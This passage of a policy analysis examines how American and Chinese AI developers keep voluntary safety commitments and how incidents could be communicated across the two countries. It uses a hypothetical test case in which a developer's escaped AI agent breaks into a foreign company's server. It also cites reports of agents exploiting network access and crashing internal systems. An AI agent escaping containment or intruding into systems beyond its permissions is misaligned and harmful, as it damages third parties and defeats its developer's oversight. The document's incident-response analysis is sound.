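The one duty with a deadline in the Seoul Commitments was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, which makes compliance fairly easy to check. AI Frontiers reported later that year that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. By June 2026, Zhipu still had no published framework and Mistral lacked a full one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

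Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, but their quality was poor. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved considerably without new ideas. The frameworks generally lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities would make a company pause development.

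An earlier American pledge had a similar record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on promises from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, though a company might reasonably keep some of its security measures secret.

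The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, graded American, Chinese and European companies on the same scale. Seven experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table adds to these grades the list that each company, or its parent, had signed.

| Company | List signed | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Overall |
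|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Seoul | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Seoul | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Both | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | Seoul | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Seoul | F | F | F |

The four companies with the highest overall grades all signed the Seoul Commitments, but so did two of the three that failed overall. A signature is therefore a poor guide to what a company does. Zhipu signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments and received the same three grades as Alibaba, which signed only the Chinese ones. Comparing signatures with overall grades is also slightly circular, because one of the 37 indicators used for grading concerns the Seoul Commitments.

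The leading companies have weakened some of their promises too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul Commitments let signatories change their approach if they explain why, so a revision is not automatically a breach. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for when a rival carries on, so a pledge to stop only if competitors stop is weaker than what the signatories promised.

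### Whether the Chinese signatories have complied

Most of the evidence on Chinese companies concerns what they publish. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year. Concordia AI released its annual report on AI safety in China in July 2026.

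A later count by SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looks far worse. It found published safety results for 31 (3.6 percent) of the 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and only nine models had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

The two findings are compatible because Concordia AI passes a company that has one result for one release, while SemiAnalysis counts every release separately. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 857 include 116 research models, and that a result for a main model did not count for its other sizes and versions. A developer that published results for its flagship but not for its nine smaller variants would score 10 percent. The period also begins more than three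 years before the Chinese companies made any commitments. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, and against assuming that a company without published results had run no tests.

Neither count directly measures compliance with the Chinese commitments. Signatories promised to test their models and to disclose capabilities, limitations, risks and safety measures. They did not clearly promise to publish test results, so a company could keep every promise and still score zero in SemiAnalysis's count.

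More worryingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber attacks, biology and loss of control, the dangers on which the two lists differ most. This is a serious gap for Zhipu and MiniMax because both have signed the Seoul Commitments, which require companies to assess severe risks and be open about how they do so. It is also concerning for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but they have not broken a promise because they have not signed the commitments.

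CAICT has started collecting its own evidence. By July 2025 it had published short summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and of little help in judging individual companies.

There are also signs of change inside the companies. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and curbs on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi. Creating a safety department is the kind of step the first Chinese commitment describes, though ByteDance did so almost two years after signing. Moonshot had not signed either list by July 2025, so its curbs probably have another cause, such as pressure from regulators or customers.

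### How far the evidence allows a comparison

The available figures do not show whether American or Chinese companies keep their promises better. Wang and colleagues scored companies on a White House pledge that no Chinese company made. Stelling and colleagues graded the quality of published frameworks, so their results exclude companies without one. The SemiAnalysis report gives no American figures. The gap between 53 percent and 3.6 percent therefore does not show that American companies are 15 times as reliable.

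The Future of Life Institute's grades are the best comparison available, but they measure safety practice in general and rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The grades still suggest that the best American companies publish much more about severe risks than Chinese companies do, and that the weakest Western companies are no better than the Chinese ones.

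A fairer test would use only duties that appear on both lists. A researcher could take ten companies from each group and check whether each one published the capabilities and limitations of its main model from the same year and described its red-teaming. This would take a few weeks and require no company's cooperation. It would leave out thresholds, where the lists do not match, and it could not show whether the red-teaming was any good.

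### What the arrangement can and cannot do

Matching commitments cost little to make. A company needs a lawyer, a policy team and its chief executive's approval, but it pays no fees. Keeping the commitments costs more, though a responsible developer would do much of that work anyway.

Separate but matching commitments are also legally safer than the alternatives. The lists of commitments are public, so a company's Entity List status makes no difference. Competition law is a small problem unless the two groups privately agree on matching wording that requires all the companies to delay releases together.

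Neither group has to trust the other, and no government can easily end the arrangement, because there is no meeting to cancel or member to expel. But the arrangement can weaken without anyone noticing, because a company can reinterpret a vague promise and each group can revise its own list without asking the other, as the Chinese group did in 2025.

The arrangement's biggest weakness is that it moves no private information between the two groups. Seoul signatories promised to "work toward information sharing", and the updated Chinese list mentions exchanging best practices, but neither text sets up a channel for doing so. Under the Seoul Commitments, companies give trusted parties, such as their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish. If Chinese signatories do the same, the most useful information will go to Beijing and Washington, and neither group of companies will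 see what the other has learned.

Verification is especially important for pauses. If an American company will pause only when its Chinese competitors do, it needs to know whether they have paused. Matching commitments could help by defining a pause the same way for everyone, but the company would still have to take its competitors' word that they had stopped.

There is also no shared body to decide whether a company has broken its promise, and each country has its own examiners. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register models for safety tests in June and July 2026, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). American and Chinese companies have little reason to accept assessments from each other's countries, whether certificates from a Chinese state think tank or grades from an American campaign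 group.

Each side could recognise the other's test results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, raised this idea in March 2026 at the first meeting of a Chinese standards group he chairs. The two sides would first need to run the same tests on the same models and get similar results. They could start with open-weight models, which both can already examine.

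Independent testing can partly check whether developers keep their safety commitments, without anyone's agreement. Concordia AI's platform monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Such testing can show that a released model helps with an attack its developer promised to prevent, but not whether the developer has a working safety team or what it does with unreleased models.

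### The test case

In the test case, a Chinese developer's escaped agent has broken into an American company's server, and the developer has the logs and a fix. Suppose both companies have signed the relevant lists.

The Chinese developer's promises would help with the first part of the problem. It has promised to have an emergency procedure, make clear who is responsible and improve its systems afterwards, so it may stop the agent sooner and keep better logs. But neither list of commitments requires a company to warn the victim or gives the company anyone to call.

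A Chinese developer whose agent caused a serious cyber incident would probably tell the Chinese authorities and nobody else. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report such incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either, although OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose their agents' intrusions. The Chinese developers' technical papers that Colville reviewed describe agents exploiting network access that their test environments already allowed, and in some cases crashing internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident on an outsider's systems. Such incidents may not have happened, or companies may leave them out of their papers.

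The fix would reach other developers slowly, because they would learn of it only when the software's maker or a Chinese state database published it. Zhipu used to keep a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which the company said were already public. It has since taken the list down and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

The American company might therefore hear nothing for weeks and spend that time investigating what looked like a Chinese attack. If the developer did send a notice, it would have to use whatever security address the company published, and the company would receive an unexpected message from a sender it didn't know. The developer could attach a few log entries as proof, but its lawyers would probably withhold the rest, as they would for an FMF observer.

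The two groups could improve this by adding the same clause to both lists. Each signatory would publish an emergency contact staffed at all hours and promise to notify an outside organisation within 24 hours of learning that one of its agents had entered that organisation's systems. The notice would not need to contain technical details. The American company would then know whom to ask on the first day, and a developer that stayed silent would be breaking a specific public promise. The developer might still stay silent if officials told it to, and the American company would still have no independent party to confirm whether the intrusion was an accident.

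## A Chinese counterpart body linked to the international one

Matching commitments give Chinese and American companies similar duties but no way to contact each other. A liaison channel would provide one. Chinese companies would form their own body, American companies would stay in the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and the two bodies would agree on what to send each other. No company would have to join an organisation run by its foreign competitors.

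The two bodies could exchange documents, observers or alerts. Documents would include draft standards, published practices and comments on them. Observers would sit in on some of the other body's meetings. Alerts would warn of a particular incident or flaw. One part-time employee at each body could handle the documents, but alerts need someone on duty at night and on holidays such as Chinese New Year and Thanksgiving.

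Standards organisations have worked this way for decades. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which set technical standards worldwide, have cooperation agreements with the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). Under a 1991 agreement, ISO and CEN exchange information, send representatives to each other's meetings and can adopt one text as both a global and a European standard. This is a good precedent for writing shared standards but a weak one for confidential warnings between rivals, since many of the same national bodies belong to both ISO and CEN.

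The national computer emergency teams of China, Japan and South Korea are a closer precedent for alerts. They signed a memorandum in 2011 on responding jointly to cyber incidents, although their governments were often on bad terms. But the three teams are not industry bodies and do not compete with each other for customers.

### The path of a message

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese developer learns something that an American developer ought to know, and the Chinese body is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The message would have to pass through six stages:

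1. The engineer's own company decides whether to send it. Lawyers check the rules on state secrets and data exports, and a senior manager approves the text. Many messages will probably stop here, because a manager who stays silent takes no visible risk.
2. The company may have to tell the government. If the message describes a software flaw, the company has two days to report it to the industry ministry, and officials may ask it to wait before telling anyone else.
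3. The AIIA's staff read the message and may consult officials themselves. They can hold it, shorten it or soften it, so that "our agent broke into a server" becomes "an abnormal network event".
4. Someone translates it. The Mandarin word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains. In English, a "safety incident" sounds like an accident and a "security incident" sounds like an attack, so a careless translator could reverse the point of the message.
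5. The FMF's staff decide which members should see it, and may ask a lawyer first if it mentions a competitor's unreleased model.
6. The American company's contact passes it to the security team, which decides whether to believe it.

If each stage took only four working hours, the message would take three working days. The reply would have to go back through the same stages. American export law would add another stage, because Huawei and Zhipu both signed the AIIA's commitments and are both on the Entity List. An American company would need to be sure that the AIIA would not forward unpublished technical details to them.

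Good design could remove much of the delay. The two bodies could agree on a short form in both languages, with fixed translations of important terms, and Chinese officials could approve in advance the kinds of message it may be used for. The sender could attach its original text with a digital signature so that the recipient could detect any changes. Ideally, the sender would write directly to the affected company and copy in the two bodies, which would confirm who the sender was and record when the message went out.

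The Chinese authorities may not accept this last version. They might support a counterpart body partly because it lets them see and approve what leaves the country, and direct messages would weaken that control.

### The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

Of the candidate bodies, the AIIA is the one with companies as members. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a prominent industry consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The think tank CAICT belongs to the same ministry.

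A Chinese counterpart body would have to collect unpublished information from competing developers, which CAICT has already tried to do. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT asked the 17 companies that had signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. The summaries CAICT later published were fairly generic, and a foreign partner might find that the AIIA's documents lack detail too.

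The AIIA's pledges of 2019 and 2020 later contributed to Chinese regulations, so a company might reasonably expect anything the alliance agreed with the FMF to become law in China. This would make the agreements stronger, but also make companies more careful about what they accepted.

The AIIA may not reach every important developer. Moonshot had not signed the alliance's commitments by July 2025, and a company that stays out of the alliance's safety work might ignore a warning sent through it.

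### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's representative in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, the government-backed organisations that study and test advanced models. China had lacked such a representative. An international network of these institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members. China was not one of them, though some individual Chinese experts attended. CnAISDA first appeared in public three months later, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit.

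None of its eight founders is a company:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are state-backed laboratories
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which are government-affiliated think tanks

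It is unclear whether any company has joined since. CnAISDA has some connection to the companies, since it released their revised commitments in July 2025. But a body without company members cannot promise that a developer will send it anything, and it has no obvious way to make a developer act on a warning from abroad.

CnAISDA also had very little capacity of its own at first. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, and its listed phone number and address were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and has employed more than 100 people full-time. CnAISDA seemed to exist mainly to represent China abroad, although several of its members test models themselves.

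Its strength is the people around it, including Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has publicly championed it. These people could help get a liaison agreement approved in Beijing, but they would be much less useful when a security engineer urgently needs an answer about a suspicious login.

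American lawyers would worry about two of CnAISDA's founders, because BAAI is on the Entity List and CCID provides testing services to China's military industry. An American company could still discuss a published standard with CnAISDA but would hesitate to send it an unpublished evaluation method.

CnAISDA and the AIIA could share the task, since CAICT belongs to the first and leads much of the second's work. CnAISDA could negotiate the agreement with the foreign side, and the AIIA could connect the companies and keep someone on duty. CAICT, which answers to the ministry, would then have a great deal of power over the channel.

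### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a much larger project, but its members are states. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by early August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China's foreign ministry later put the number of founding members at 38 and said China had been the first to ratify the agreement.

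Companies have almost no formal role in the organisation. A council of member states makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Under Article 9 of the agreement, corporations may give money if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The council can grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, but the FMF is neither. The council can also set up working groups, which might include company experts, but only at the governments' invitation.

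The membership is another obstacle. The United States has not joined, and no other G7 or EU country had joined when The Business Times published *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* in the autumn. The members include Russia, Iran and Cuba, so an American company that sent technical information to the body would face much stricter export rules than those for most of China, and few would want to try.

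WAICO could still affect the liaison channel from outside. Its functions include coordinating its members' governance rules and technical standards. If it adopted a Chinese incident form or safety test, the FMF would have to negotiate over a text that dozens of governments had already accepted.

### The 2024 standards proposal

A similar proposal already exists for government institutes rather than companies. In 2024, before CnAISDA existed, Fort compared three groupings in which AI safety institutes could help write standards for frontier AI. She judged each by how quickly it could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its work, and how much technical expertise it would have. The Seoul Declaration in the table is a statement by governments, separate from the Seoul Commitments that companies signed.

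| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration, including the US | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US, perhaps with the other signatories, and China | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

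In the grouping with China, the American institute and perhaps its allies would negotiate with a Chinese institution as a separate party. Fort suggested CAICT and BAAI as the closest Chinese equivalents at the time. She expected these negotiations to be faster than the traditional process, in which many countries must agree and revisions typically come every five years. The United States and China could address their particular complaints about each other, and any other countries present could mediate. Both have experts who know standards work well. A text both supported would probably spread to other countries, since it would come from the largest AI developers.

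Fort also saw several difficulties. China might not want to join a forum made up mostly of American partners, so she allowed for a version with only the American and Chinese institutions. The talks would probably happen behind closed doors and leave out companies, civil society and most countries. They would need strong political support, which American suspicion of China's conduct in international organisations makes hard to get. She thought negotiating in a smaller forum might avoid some of this suspicion and put the two sides on an equal footing.

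The ratings are one researcher's untested judgments, but the choice of incident response as a suitable subject is convincing. Two governments can agree on whom to call and what to say in an incident without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, which they would have to do to set a safety threshold. The same should be true of the FMF and the AIIA.

Replacing the institutes with industry bodies would solve one of Fort's problems, because the companies would take part, and they know their own systems better than any government does. But outsiders might suspect that competitors were writing rules to suit themselves. The two bodies could reduce this suspicion by publishing drafts and submitting finished texts to the ISO/IEC committee, where countries outside the talks could amend them.

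Since Fort wrote, the American and British institutes have both changed. President Trump rescinded the previous administration's main AI order in January 2025, and the American institute's director resigned soon afterwards. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its core functions. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. China signed the final statement of the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain declined to.

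These changes make either institute less likely to lead talks with China on safety standards. The two institutes have continued their technical work, and jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026. But they may feel little need to negotiate, because anyone can examine an open-weight model like K3 without a Chinese partner. The political support that Fort thought necessary may be slightly easier to find now that the two governments have announced an AI dialogue. An industry channel would depend less on the institutes, but American companies would still want to know that Washington did not object.

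### Equal standing and closer state involvement

Through a counterpart body, Chinese companies would negotiate as one of two parties, and no text would bind them until their own body had accepted it. They could not get these terms as a seventh or eighth member of the FMF. This arrangement largely meets Cai Cuihong's demand for reciprocity. It also gives companies political cover. A manager in Hangzhou may have to explain sending an incident form straight to an American competitor, but one who sends it to the AIIA is taking part in a Chinese programme.

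Singer and colleagues make a broader argument for this approach. They think safety ideas may last longer when each country builds them into its own institutions than when an international framework imposes them. Their main example is the creation of CnAISDA, and they also cite the Chinese companies' commitments. Both examples show that ideas can spread this way, but they are weaker evidence that companies act on them, because most Chinese developers publish little about severe risks.

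The drawback is that the state becomes more involved in the exchange. In the FMF, an engineer can tell a competitor about an embarrassing failure without first telling a regulator. If an engineer in China has to go through a body that the industry ministry guides, the ministry may learn of the failure before anyone abroad does. Companies will then report fewer failures, or describe them too vaguely to be of much use. American companies will assume that anything they send to the AIIA reaches the ministry.

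An official channel could also replace informal ones. Some Chinese and American researchers already know one another and can message each other when something goes wrong. If Chinese officials told companies to use only the AIIA, the two sides could end up with less contact than before. A liaison agreement should therefore state that companies may still contact each other directly.

The other danger is that each body will develop its own rules and then defend them. This has already begun. In July 2026 a research centre led by the industry ministry started recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark will cover 31 specific risks across content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will include jailbreaks. The FMF has its own jailbreak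 scale, which covers only cyber attacks. Within a few years a Chinese company could score well on one system and an American company on the other, leaving customers and regulators with no way to compare them.

By then, companies and testing firms would have paid for the tests, and certificates would depend on them. SESEC asks whether WAICO's members, most of which have limited technical capabilities of their own, will develop standards together or just adopt Chinese ones. If they adopt Chinese ones, Chinese companies will have a larger market for their certificates and less reason to accept a common test.

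There is still time to avoid most of this, because the two sides are working on overlapping subjects. Concordia AI reports that in January 2025 the Chinese cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released a draft plan that included future standards on loss of control, agent safety and risk assessment. The FMF and the AIIA could begin with a table that matches Chinese terms and tests to American ones and marks those with no counterpart. They could also exchange drafts before either body approves them, because a definition is much easier to change then than after 20 companies have built their procedures around it.

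A liaison channel would survive some shocks that would break up a shared organisation. If the United States put another Chinese developer on the Entity List, the FMF would not have to expel that company, and the two bodies could continue to exchange published documents. But the channel would depend on a few people at each end. If the United States listed CAICT, or if Beijing told the AIIA to stop replying, every company would lose the channel at once.

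### The test case

With a well-designed channel, the Chinese developer's security team uses the agreed form to tell the American company that the developer's escaped agent broke into the company's server. It copies the AIIA and the FMF. The duty officers confirm within an hour or two that the message is genuine. The American company knows the same day whose agent it was, and has a few log entries to check. This would be about as fast as if the Chinese developer were a full member of the FMF.

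If the link between the two bodies is poorly designed, the AIIA has to wait for an official to approve the notice. If the incident happens on a Friday, the American company may hear nothing until the middle of the following week. By then it may have called in the FBI and told reporters that China attacked it, and Chinese officials may be even less willing to approve a message that looks like a confession.

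The AIIA's confirmation would establish who sent the notice but would do little to show that the intrusion was an accident. An organisation guided by a Chinese ministry will not reassure an American company that suspects Chinese intelligence. The developer's logs would be better evidence. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could examine them and report what happened, but the American company would have the same doubts about either.

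The AIIA could be more useful in getting the fix to other developers. The developer still could not freely send details of an unpublished flaw abroad. But the ministry that receives reports of such flaws also guides the AIIA, so the alliance is better placed than any single company to ask for permission or to get the maker to publish quickly. The FMF could then tell its members that a fix was available.

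Going through CnAISDA would probably be slower, unless CnAISDA has since hired staff to handle alerts. Its senior figures could still help if the incident became a diplomatic dispute, because they could explain the incident to Chinese officials and to foreign experts who know them. WAICO would be of little use because the United States is not a member.

The American company could also use the channel to make the first inquiry if the developer stayed silent. It could send the FMF the time of the intrusion and the addresses it came from, and the AIIA could ask all its members whether one of their agents was responsible. The American company would not have to accuse anyone in public or guess which developer to contact. A developer that hoped to stay silent would then have to lie to its own industry body, which is harder than ignoring an email from abroad. But if Chinese intelligence had sent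 the agent, it would learn from the question what the American investigators had found.

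## A separate dialogue between companies, run by a third party

A company dialogue needs only a host and perhaps 20 people who agree to come, whereas a liaison channel needs two organisations willing to deal with each other. The host, or convenor, can be a think tank, a university or a mediation organisation, and it usually pays for the meeting. The companies do not become members of anything, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) continues as before.

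Unofficial talks about AI between American and Chinese experts are fairly common, but talks that include developers from both countries seem to be rare. At one unofficial meeting in 2026, a Chinese participant asked an American developer for its newest model, which alarmed the White House.

### How to set one up

The convenor has to be acceptable to both governments and know the right people inside the companies. Two organisations, one from each country, can share the job. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI in national security this way since 2019. Each partner can explain the dialogue to its own government, but either government can end it by pressuring the partner in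 its own country.

A single convenor from a third country would let Chinese engineers take part without going through a Chinese institution such as the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Officials may trust such a convenor less because they know it less well, but it still seems better for a company dialogue if it briefs both governments. Geneva and Singapore are sensible places to meet because China informally limits travel to the United States.

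The convenor should invite people by name, because a company asked for a delegate will probably send someone from public affairs. The most useful participants are the person who runs tests for dangerous capabilities and the person colleagues phone when a system misbehaves. Four companies from each country could each send these two people, and the group would still be small enough for a real conversation. Each company should also state in writing what its staff may agree to without seeking approval, such as trying out a draft incident form or sharing an emergency phone number.

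Many unofficial meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. This is too permissive for competitors, who could use the information to improve their products. The convenor could adopt the limit in the FMF's information-sharing agreement, which allows recipients to use information only for safety and security purposes. Speakers are also easier to identify in a small group. If only one Chinese company present has tested an agent on power-grid software, a remark about "a Chinese developer's power-grid test" identifies the company. Participants should therefore agree on the wording of anything they plan to repeat outside the meeting, including to their governments.

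Lawyers for the companies would clear the agenda and the papers before anyone travels. They would remove prices, release dates and unpublished technical details that need an export licence, and Chinese lawyers would check the rules on data and state secrets. They would also have to consider China's new AI export controls, which Concordia AI covered in its newsletter in October 2026. If staff from Zhipu or Huawei attend, the agenda should keep to published work and the drafting of public standards. But conversations drift, so a lawyer with the power to stop them should sit in the room.

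The group should publish at least the names of the convenor, funders and participating companies, and the subjects discussed. It should decide before the meeting whether to publish anything more. If it waits until the last afternoon, one side may want a joint statement that the other has no permission to sign.

### Three dialogues compared

The record includes one dialogue with American developers but no Chinese ones, one with a few people from both, and one with neither.

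| Dialogue | Convenor | Developers with staff present | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva meetings, July and October 2023 | Shaikh Group | OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere; no major Chinese developer | None known |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Safe AI Forum | Anthropic and StepFun, through individual scientists | Statements with named signatories |
| Digital-economy dialogue, October 2025 round | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund | None | A joint text with recommendations and lists of delegates |

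The Geneva meetings came closest to a company dialogue. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East, brought together OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere with experts from Tsinghua University and Chinese state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Google DeepMind did not attend either but was briefed on the talks, according to DailyAI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics* reports that the American companies sent both scientists and policy experts.

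The participants discussed the risks of the technology, investment in safety research, and proposals made at the UN Security Council in July 2023 and for the British AI summit that November. Those subjects suited professors and policy staff. But if an American engineer had explained a better way to test a model, none of the Chinese experts could have used it on a major company's next release. They could only have passed it on to a company. Some were well placed to do so, since Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, but these accounts don't show that any of them did.

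The meetings stayed secret until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024, and other outlets soon picked up the story. The headline of the Virginia Star's article, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), shows how such talks can look to a suspicious reader. Salman Shaikh, the group's founder, described an innocuous main aim to the Financial Times, which was to draw attention to the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities of widely used AI models. The Asia Business Daily reports that the American, Chinese and British governments also knew about the meetings in advance. The companies would have been less exposed if the convenor had announced the meetings itself, even without saying who attended.

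The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of scientists. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Cold War scientific meetings that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. The dialogues took place near Oxford in 2023, and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Beijing, participants proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

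*Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a few participants who work for developers, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. It also lists Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT. The profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* show outsiders which meeting's statement each person signed. The Geneva meetings offered much less transparency. However, a scientist's signature does not bind an employer. Neither StepFun nor Anthropic promised to respect any red line when Zhu and Bowman took part.

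The digital-economy dialogue has the most detailed published results. Its eighth round took place in Beijing over four days in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) sets out what the participants agreed. The eight Americans included Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, as well as investors, an insurance executive, a trade association official and the China analyst Paul Triolo. The Chinese side consisted mostly of academics and industry association officials. Some participants came from companies, but none from a frontier AI developer.

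The delegates noticed this gap. They recommended bringing AI companies into future dialogues and proposed a high-level dialogue on loss of control, "consisting of leading labs and AI safety experts" and free from bilateral pressures. They also thought that making the two countries' evaluation methods compatible was a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. This would be a good agenda for a company dialogue, and a modest one, since two companies can compare how they score the same test without agreeing on what score is safe.

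The companies should talk separately because the rest of the text covers tariffs, rare earths, semiconductor controls and a process for removing companies from control lists. Anthropic supports strict limits on chips for China, so it could hardly sign such a document, even if it agreed with the passages on safety. A Chinese company on the Entity List might attend mainly for the removal process.

### How many dialogues include Chinese developers

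Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Thorbecke also gives a figure of a dozen since 2023, but includes Track 1.5 talks. Neither says how many of the 12 included Chinese developers. At least one did, through StepFun's co-founder, if the count includes the International Dialogues. The figure is good evidence that experts from both sides talk to one another, but we can infer very little from it about companies.

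A higher track does not bring in more developers either. The third round of a separate China-US Track 1.5 dialogue, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026, had AI and trade on its agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities, think tanks and the Asia Society among those present, but names no AI company.

These dialogues may still have had some influence on governments. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the first official American-Chinese meeting on AI, in May 2024. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, states in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that Track 2 statements informed later official negotiations. Both claims are plausible but hard to test, since the governments might have met anyway. They also concern effects on diplomats,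 whereas a company dialogue would need to change what a developer tests, fixes or reports. There is little public evidence that any existing dialogue has done so.

### The request in Singapore

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted a closed Track 2 meeting in Singapore in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. At the meeting, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff to give China access to the model, and they refused. The New York Times revealed the exchange on 11 May, two days before President Trump's trip to Beijing.

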